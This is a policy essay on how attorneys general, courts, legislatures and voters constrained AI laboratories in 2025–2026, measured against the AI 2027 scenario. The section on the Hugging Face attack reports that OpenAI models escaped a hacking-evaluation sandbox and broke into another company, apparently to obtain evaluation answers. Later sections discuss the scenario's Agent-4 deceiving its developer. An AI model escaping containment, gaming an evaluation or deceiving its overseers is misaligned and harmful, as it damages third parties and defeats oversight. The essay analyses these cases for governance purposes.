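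Neither attorney general had a formal veto. If OpenAI had gone ahead without their agreement, they would have had to ask a judge to stop or undo the restructuring. But the possibility of a lawsuit was enough to hold up the deal, because investors don't like putting billions into a company whose structure a court may later undo. OpenAI also had a deadline, because in March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

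### From the first plan to the settlement

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. OpenAI published its proposal that December. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. According to Not For Private Gain, the group of critics named after the April 2025 letter, the charity would become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety.

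Ebrahim (2026) points out that the board of a public benefit corporation decides how to weigh the different interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the board for weighing those interests badly, so the public would have had to rely on investors to complain that OpenAI gave too much weight to profit.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was also investigating. The Markup (2025) reported that his office had asked OpenAI about asset transfers, the restructuring plan and the value of the charity's assets.

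In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the proposal and announced that the charity would keep control of the new company. The Delaware office attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They had an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also mentioned its discussions with them when it announced the change. The former employees' letter had appeared about two weeks earlier, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was already suing the company. The letter and the lawsuit may have helped, but neither the former employees nor Musk could give OpenAI the legal clearance it wanted.

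The negotiations lasted until late October, more than a year after Jennings began. Bonta's office signed its memorandum with OpenAI, Jennings issued a "statement of no objection", and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

The review is evidence against the claim in *AI 2027* that legal institutions are too slow to matter. Two state attorneys general took a year and still changed what OpenAI did, because it had good reason to wait for them. They had what Coleman called the power to prevent action. However, they delayed a change of ownership and control. OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval to train new models, and it kept doing so throughout the review.

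The table compares OpenAI's old structure with the first proposal and the settlement.

| | Old structure | Proposal of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The charity's board controls the company | Shareholders | The charity's board |
| What directors weigh in safety decisions | The charity's mission | Mission, profit and other interests | The mission only |
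| Who can halt a release on safety grounds | The charity's board | The company's board | The charity's safety committee |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |

The charity also received a stake of about 26% in the company, and that stake was then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Despite this minority stake, the charity appoints all the directors because it holds a special class of shares called Class N.

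### The conditions on safety

Under both states' terms, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. The company's mission must be identical to the charity's.

The charity's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees how the company develops and deploys models. The committee can require changes, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. Within a year of the restructuring, a second member of the charity's board also had to be someone who wasn't a director of the company.

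The California memorandum gives Bonta's office some additional rights. Senior company staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of a charity board committee twice a year. The charity must give the office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in the charity's right to choose directors. The office can hire experts to examine such a change at the charity's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

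These conditions would help most where a company wants to release a dangerous product because it needs the money. They would help less with the vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The rule excludes profit as a reason to continue, but a director could still vote to continue out of a sincere belief that beating China serves the mission.

Agent-4 was also running inside the company, so there was no release to halt. Kolter's committee oversees development as well as deployment, and under the memorandum it will have an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety, so it may be able to stop internal use too. But the strongest power spelled out in the agreement is over releases. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract that defines the approval right, as Not For Private Gain (2026) asked it to in September.

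### Whether the charity is really in control

Some critics thought the charity's control was mostly nominal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. The charity's board had tried to do so in 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within five days.

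The overlap between the boards gives this criticism some force. In September 2026 every director of the charity except Kolter was also a director of the company. These directors therefore supervise themselves, and they receive annual training on which duty applies to which board. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but each joined both boards. With a month left before the deadline, it had not named the second independent member that the agreement requires.

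The safety committee has done more than Weissman might have expected. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked the company to delay two releases, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee can influence a release date, but weaker evidence that it could win a serious dispute with the company, since nobody has disclosed how long the delays were or what they cost.

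The committee also depends on the company for most of its information. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the charity had staff to help them supervise the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the company "ensures safety" and described the charity as a grantmaking organisation, which is close to the role OpenAI originally proposed for it.

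Critics disagreed about what to ask for instead. Not For Private Gain wanted the charity to keep control, and regards the settlement as a major loss that still preserved something important. A CalMatters (2025) opinion piece published three months before the settlement called on the attorneys general to move OpenAI's charitable assets to a fully independent nonprofit. That nonprofit could have spent its money without worrying about OpenAI's share price, but it would have had little say over the models unless it kept the power to appoint OpenAI's directors. I think control was more important to save, because the danger comes from the models and other philanthropists can give money away.

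Under the memorandum, the charity's own board can still decide to give up that control by surrendering the Class N shares. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control, which would give Bonta's office three weeks to review the plan and, if necessary, go to court. The first review took more than a year. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would test these terms.

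California also wanted OpenAI to stay in the state. The first condition in the memorandum concerns keeping the company's headquarters there, and much of the preamble is about jobs, growth and taxes. An official who has just persuaded a company to stay may hesitate to stop its most profitable product. Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement, so nobody else can enforce it. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that when the coalition EyesOnOpenAI objected to a contract with the chip company Cerebras, it had to ask Bonta to investigate.

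### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce the charity's purpose himself. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, first in state court and then in federal court, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own profit.

Musk first needed standing, the right to bring a case. Donors usually can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose, because the money is no longer theirs and the attorney general represents the public. Musk argued that he had given his money for a specific purpose, which created a charitable trust that he could enforce. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the money without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce.

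In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until the trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win, and she considered it a toss-up whether Musk's donations had created a trust. She offered him an early trial instead. After that, only the two attorneys general were holding up the deal. By the time the trial began in April 2026, OpenAI had been operating under its new structure for six months.

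A private plaintiff also chooses which remedies to seek. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), the only remedy Musk proposed in January 2026 was for OpenAI's charity to pay him more than $100 billion. By the trial, he wanted up to $150 billion to go to the charity, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and the for-profit company to be dismantled. These later demands would have served the public much better than the first, which would have made a charity for all of humanity pay the founder of a rival AI company.

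On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding at once and dismissed the case. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust, so the same delay would probably not have defeated a suit by Bonta.

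Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought the appeal might be hard to win. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk first knew about the alleged betrayal is largely factual. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the appeal had been reported, and the restructuring remained in place.

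The lawsuit still put OpenAI's leaders under oath, which is how the public learned about the safety committee's two delays. It also showed that a single judge could decide the company's future. If Musk had sued in time and proved his case, Gonzalez Rogers could have considered removing the chief executive and dismantling the company, six months after two states had cleared it. Musk had a rival company, but unlike the rival executives who agree not to sue in *AI 2027*, he was not bought off.

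### After the attack on Hugging Face

The October settlement had its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

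OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent it. On 27 June they connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later, after repairs. Not For Private Gain points out that the settlement was supposed to govern decisions of this kind. Kolter's committee has the power to halt a release, but that power is of little use if an engineer decides that nothing needs halting. By September OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

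The attorneys general reacted more quickly than they did to the restructuring. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

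A state can make that accusation against any company, whether or not a charity controls it, and the office's summary of the case doesn't mention the 2025 agreement. The suit therefore seems to rest at least partly on powers Bonta already had. Neither he nor Jennings appears to have gone to court specifically to enforce the conditions. The agreement may still have helped in private, since it entitles Bonta's office to regular meetings where it can ask difficult questions.

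Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. OpenAI slowed some of its training in August but restarted its largest run on 28 August, before the subpoena arrived. A court may eventually order penalties or better safeguards, and that prospect could make every laboratory more careful. But if the models had done something irreversible in July, a lawsuit in November would have been too late.

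### Laboratories that were never charities

The attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, were able to change OpenAI's plans almost entirely because it began as a charity. They could extract safety commitments mainly because its founders had promised that its work would benefit humanity. If the founders had started an ordinary company in 2015, the attorneys general would have had no comparable grounds to object in 2025. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls, and Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company, so neither would need to satisfy an attorney general that a restructuring protected charitable assets.

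Other laboratories are still exposed to investigations and lawsuits. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, and The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that his office was investigating Musk's company xAI in February. A state can also investigate a company whose home is elsewhere. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, although Alabama had no part in the restructuring. Because there are 50 states, a laboratory would find it hard to win over every attorney general who might sue. But attorneys general usually use these powers after something has gone wrong.

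Merger law is the closest equivalent that applies in advance. Companies must notify the federal government before a large merger, and state attorneys general can ask a court to block one even if federal regulators approve it. They might well have sued to block OpenBrain's merger with its rivals in *AI 2027*. The states could have lost, because the Defense Production Act gives companies some protection from such claims, but the merger would at least have come before a judge.

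None of this would let a state inspect a model before its developer uses it. A state would need a new law to do that at a laboratory not tied to a charity.

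## The fight over state AI laws: legislatures, governors and voters

California's legislature passed a bill of roughly that kind, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. The vote was 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Overriding him required two thirds of both houses. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short of the 54 it needed in the Assembly, so Newsom had decisive leverage over it.

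### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol describing when the developer would shut it down. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an annual independent audit. It would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

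The bill also banned the use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The ban exempted training and evaluating the model, but not other uses inside the company, so it would probably have covered OpenBrain's use of Agent-4 for research. The attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation.

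Wiener had already weakened the bill after advice from the industry, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it anyway, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. That is a good reason to regulate some smaller models too, but a weak one for exempting the largest. He also wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Agent-4 might have escaped regulation under that test, since it does AI research inside a software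 company, which doesn't look high-risk unless you know what the research is for.

Newsom did agree that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked for a law based more firmly on evidence and convened a group of experts to help design one.

### Two narrower laws

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the experts' report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model and send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

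These summaries would cover the internal models that Britain's agreement with OpenBrain does not cover in *AI 2027*. But SB 53 doesn't ban the use of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down. A developer that breaks the law's main rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model trained on $1 billion worth of computing power.

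Even SB 53 started out stronger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the final vote, lists the changes legislators had made to satisfy opponents. They had removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, dropped whistleblower protections for contractors, and let companies keep their assessments of internal risks from the public.

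Legislators also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, a change that mattered within a year. Under the final law, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if the model kills or injures someone or does catastrophic damage. This probably explains why OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 would also have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might have had to tell the attorney general within three days.

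New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains. This gave her a strong bargaining position, and legislators agreed to amend the law in return for her signature. The deal replaced a threshold based on computing costs with one of $500 million in revenue and lowered the fines, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the changes brought the act into line with California's law. The state Senate approved the changes 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

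The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the two laws. The New York column draws partly on Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Main target | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
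| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What the attorney general can sue for | Fines, damages and an injunction | Fines | Fines for missing reports or false statements |

Both governors could block a bill, and they used that power to shape the content of the laws, because legislators had to write a bill the governor would sign. The new office that RAISE creates in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, which could strengthen that law again.

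### Washington tries to cancel the state laws

Companies that disliked these laws could also hope that Congress would preempt them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. With that margin, no single senator could have changed the result, but the Senate as a body could decide whether the moratorium survived. If it had stayed in the bill, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later.

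President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court ruling or an act of Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) observed that New York and California were now setting the country's AI safety rules in practice, while Congress struggled to agree on any.

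In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the block applied to laws on AI development, which would probably have included SB 53 and RAISE. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year. The draft would thus have restored at the federal level the audits that California had removed from SB 53. House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

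Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October, and describes a dispute over Colorado's AI law as the test case in the courts. Since December 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move towards preempting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

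*AI 2027* lists preemption among the favours the White House could do for OpenBrain, but the scenario makes it look easier than it has been. The White House spent the year after the executive order trying to get rid of state AI laws, and California's remained. Congress might act faster in an emergency, but a president who wants to help one company can't simply cancel the states' laws.

### What voters want and what they have changed

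The clearest evidence of public opinion in 2026 concerns datacentres. In a Gallup survey that spring, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI datacentre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% gave environmental or quality-of-life concerns as their reason. The survey is weak evidence that the public wants AI itself to slow down, because someone could oppose a local datacentre for those reasons and still want American companies to train better models as fast as possible elsewhere.

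*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected datacentres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Slade and colleagues, who favour such restrictions, count 47 measures in ten states and report that 77% of the votes were for restriction. Those measures drew about 266,000 votes in all, an average of fewer than 6,000 each, so most of the places were small. Opposition in them was presumably already strong enough to get a measure onto the ballot.

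These voters had power over what companies could build in their area, but a company that loses one site can look for another. If enough towns refuse, computing power will grow more slowly, though the effect would take years and wouldn't interrupt a training run in an existing datacentre.

AI's effect on the elections for Congress is harder to judge. Democrats won control, and Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to datacentres helped shape important races. Newsweek rated members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) were "AI boosters". That figure is hard to interpret without the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If the two shares were similar, the losses don't suggest that voters punished Republicans for supporting AI.

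Voters had other reasons to be angry with Republicans. Newsweek lists President Trump's record, the cost of living and corruption among the campaign's main subjects. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district, but the result in a single district can't separate the effect of datacentres from the effects of these other issues. A better test would compare similar districts with and without a planned datacentre.

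### Money for and against the state laws

Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan.

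The biggest fight between the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the contest accounted for roughly two fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

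Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's supporters had outspent his opponents by almost two to one. So the result doesn't show that his opponents' spending defeated him, or that voters rejected his law, the RAISE Act. The act had become law months earlier, and his defeat didn't change it. His loss might still discourage other state legislators who are thinking about writing AI laws, which would suit Leading the Future.

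After the primaries the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

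Win rates are a poor measure of what such money achieves. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI groups, boasted of backing the winner in 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

No one has shown that any of this has affected a decision to train or release a model. The election is more likely to affect preemption. House Democrats rejected the June draft and will control the chamber from January 2027, so a bill to override the state laws will probably have to offer them more in return.

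### A state law in October 2027

Suppose these laws applied to OpenBrain when its researchers write their memo about Agent-4. Under SB 53, one kind of critical incident occurs, even if no one is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour is excluded. OpenBrain would have 15 days after discovering such an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's deadline for a reportable incident would be 72 hours.

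The executives could argue that they had discovered nothing yet, because the evidence was circumstantial. But a researcher who disagreed could go to California's attorney general instead of leaking the memo. SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger.

State officials could therefore learn about Agent-4 in October, with about two months left to stop it, but SB 53 gives them little power to act. The Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it can't order the company to stop. A $1 million fine wouldn't slow OpenBrain down. The attorney general would have to rely on more general powers, and Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack took almost four months.

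SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a much better case. In an emergency a judge can issue a temporary order within days, and the researchers' memo would have been good evidence that using Agent-4 posed an unreasonable risk. OpenBrain would already have had to build a way to shut Agent-4 down. The ban didn't extend to training, so the company could have kept training a successor unless that broke its own safety protocol. But Agent-4 was doing most of the research for that successor, so taking it offline would have slowed the work considerably.

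A legislature couldn't fill this gap once the crisis had begun. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, and the RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after legislators first passed it. The audits in the Obernolte-Trahan draft would also be too infrequent, because OpenBrain gets from Agent-3 to Agent-4 in about six months. The state would need the power to stop a model before the crisis began, and there is still time to create it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the legislature could send his successor a bill with the injunction power he vetoed.

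Even then, the President might be able to get around it. SB 1047 made an exception where its safety duties strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with the federal government, and SB 53 has a similar one. If California went to court to stop Agent-4, the White House could amend OpenBrain's Pentagon contract again, this time to require the company to keep Agent-4 running.

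## Anthropic against the Pentagon in 2026: what the courts could do

In *AI 2027*, the White House would need OpenBrain's signature to amend its contract with the company. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to sign terms that would let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose, because it wouldn't allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump and his defence secretary then barred the company from federal work, and Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon. *AI 2027* has no scene like this, so the two cases are useful evidence of what judges can do when a president and a frontier laboratory disagree.

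### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the military use it to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence, but its terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these terms only through the contract. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the final ruling in the San Francisco case, Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

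That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped all but the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the forced merger in AI 2027, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

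Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. Anthropic's refusal couldn't stop the Pentagon from hiring another company.

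### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon made the label official under two laws, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The older one, from 2011, protects the military's most sensitive computer systems and defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert one. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to purchasing across the government and covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

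Anthropic challenged the first label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. It couldn't challenge the second label there, because Congress sends disputes under the 2018 law straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

Each court could remove only one label, and either label was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's most sensitive systems. Anthropic therefore had to win both cases. If the cases had been independent and Anthropic had had an even chance in each, its chance of winning both would have been one in four.

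Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. It suspended the first label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second label while they considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly and did so in May.

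### Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin issued her final ruling without a trial, because the two sides didn't dispute the important facts. She based it mainly on the First Amendment. A company claiming retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway.

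Much of the evidence about motive came from the government itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo justifying the label, and complained in it that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the negotiations had become public. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which suggests he did not expect Anthropic to sabotage American weapons.

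The memo also got an important fact wrong. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests every new model before using it. By the summer the government had stopped defending this part of the memo. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if officials had given it a chance to respond before punishing it. Lin held that not doing so violated its right to due process.

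She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond the 2011 law, since Anthropic wasn't an adversary and the law gave him no power to order a boycott. She rejected one constitutional claim against Trump's ban and the claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry it out. Anthropic won on its other claims. It got a permanent injunction and the cancellation of the first label, according to Gellis and Masnick in *supply chain risk*, a collection of Techdirt articles.

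Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin accepted it was free to do, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

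### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Press accounts in the court record concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested the dispute was a misunderstanding.

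Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. He held that a company can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had pointed out that it had no kill switch, but Katsas replied that the military would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would decide how to train them.

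This is a better argument than Michael's, though it leaves out the Pentagon's own tests. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every other large AI model is also a black box, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Opacity alone therefore can't justify replacing Claude with one of them. The case against Anthropic depends on whether the Pentagon could trust the company, and the Pentagon distrusted it partly because of its public statements.

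The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, since he had said he would impose the label if Anthropic refused. Lin replied that the government's later filings showed it feared hidden changes to Claude, and that signing would not have removed this fear. But a refusal to sign a military contract doesn't explain a ban at civilian agencies, or an order to contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic. Those measures were before Lin and not the D.C. Circuit, so each court may have been largely right about the measures that only it could review.

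Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the 2018 law, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it meant something similarly hostile and deceptive. But Anthropic had openly enforced terms that the government disliked. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

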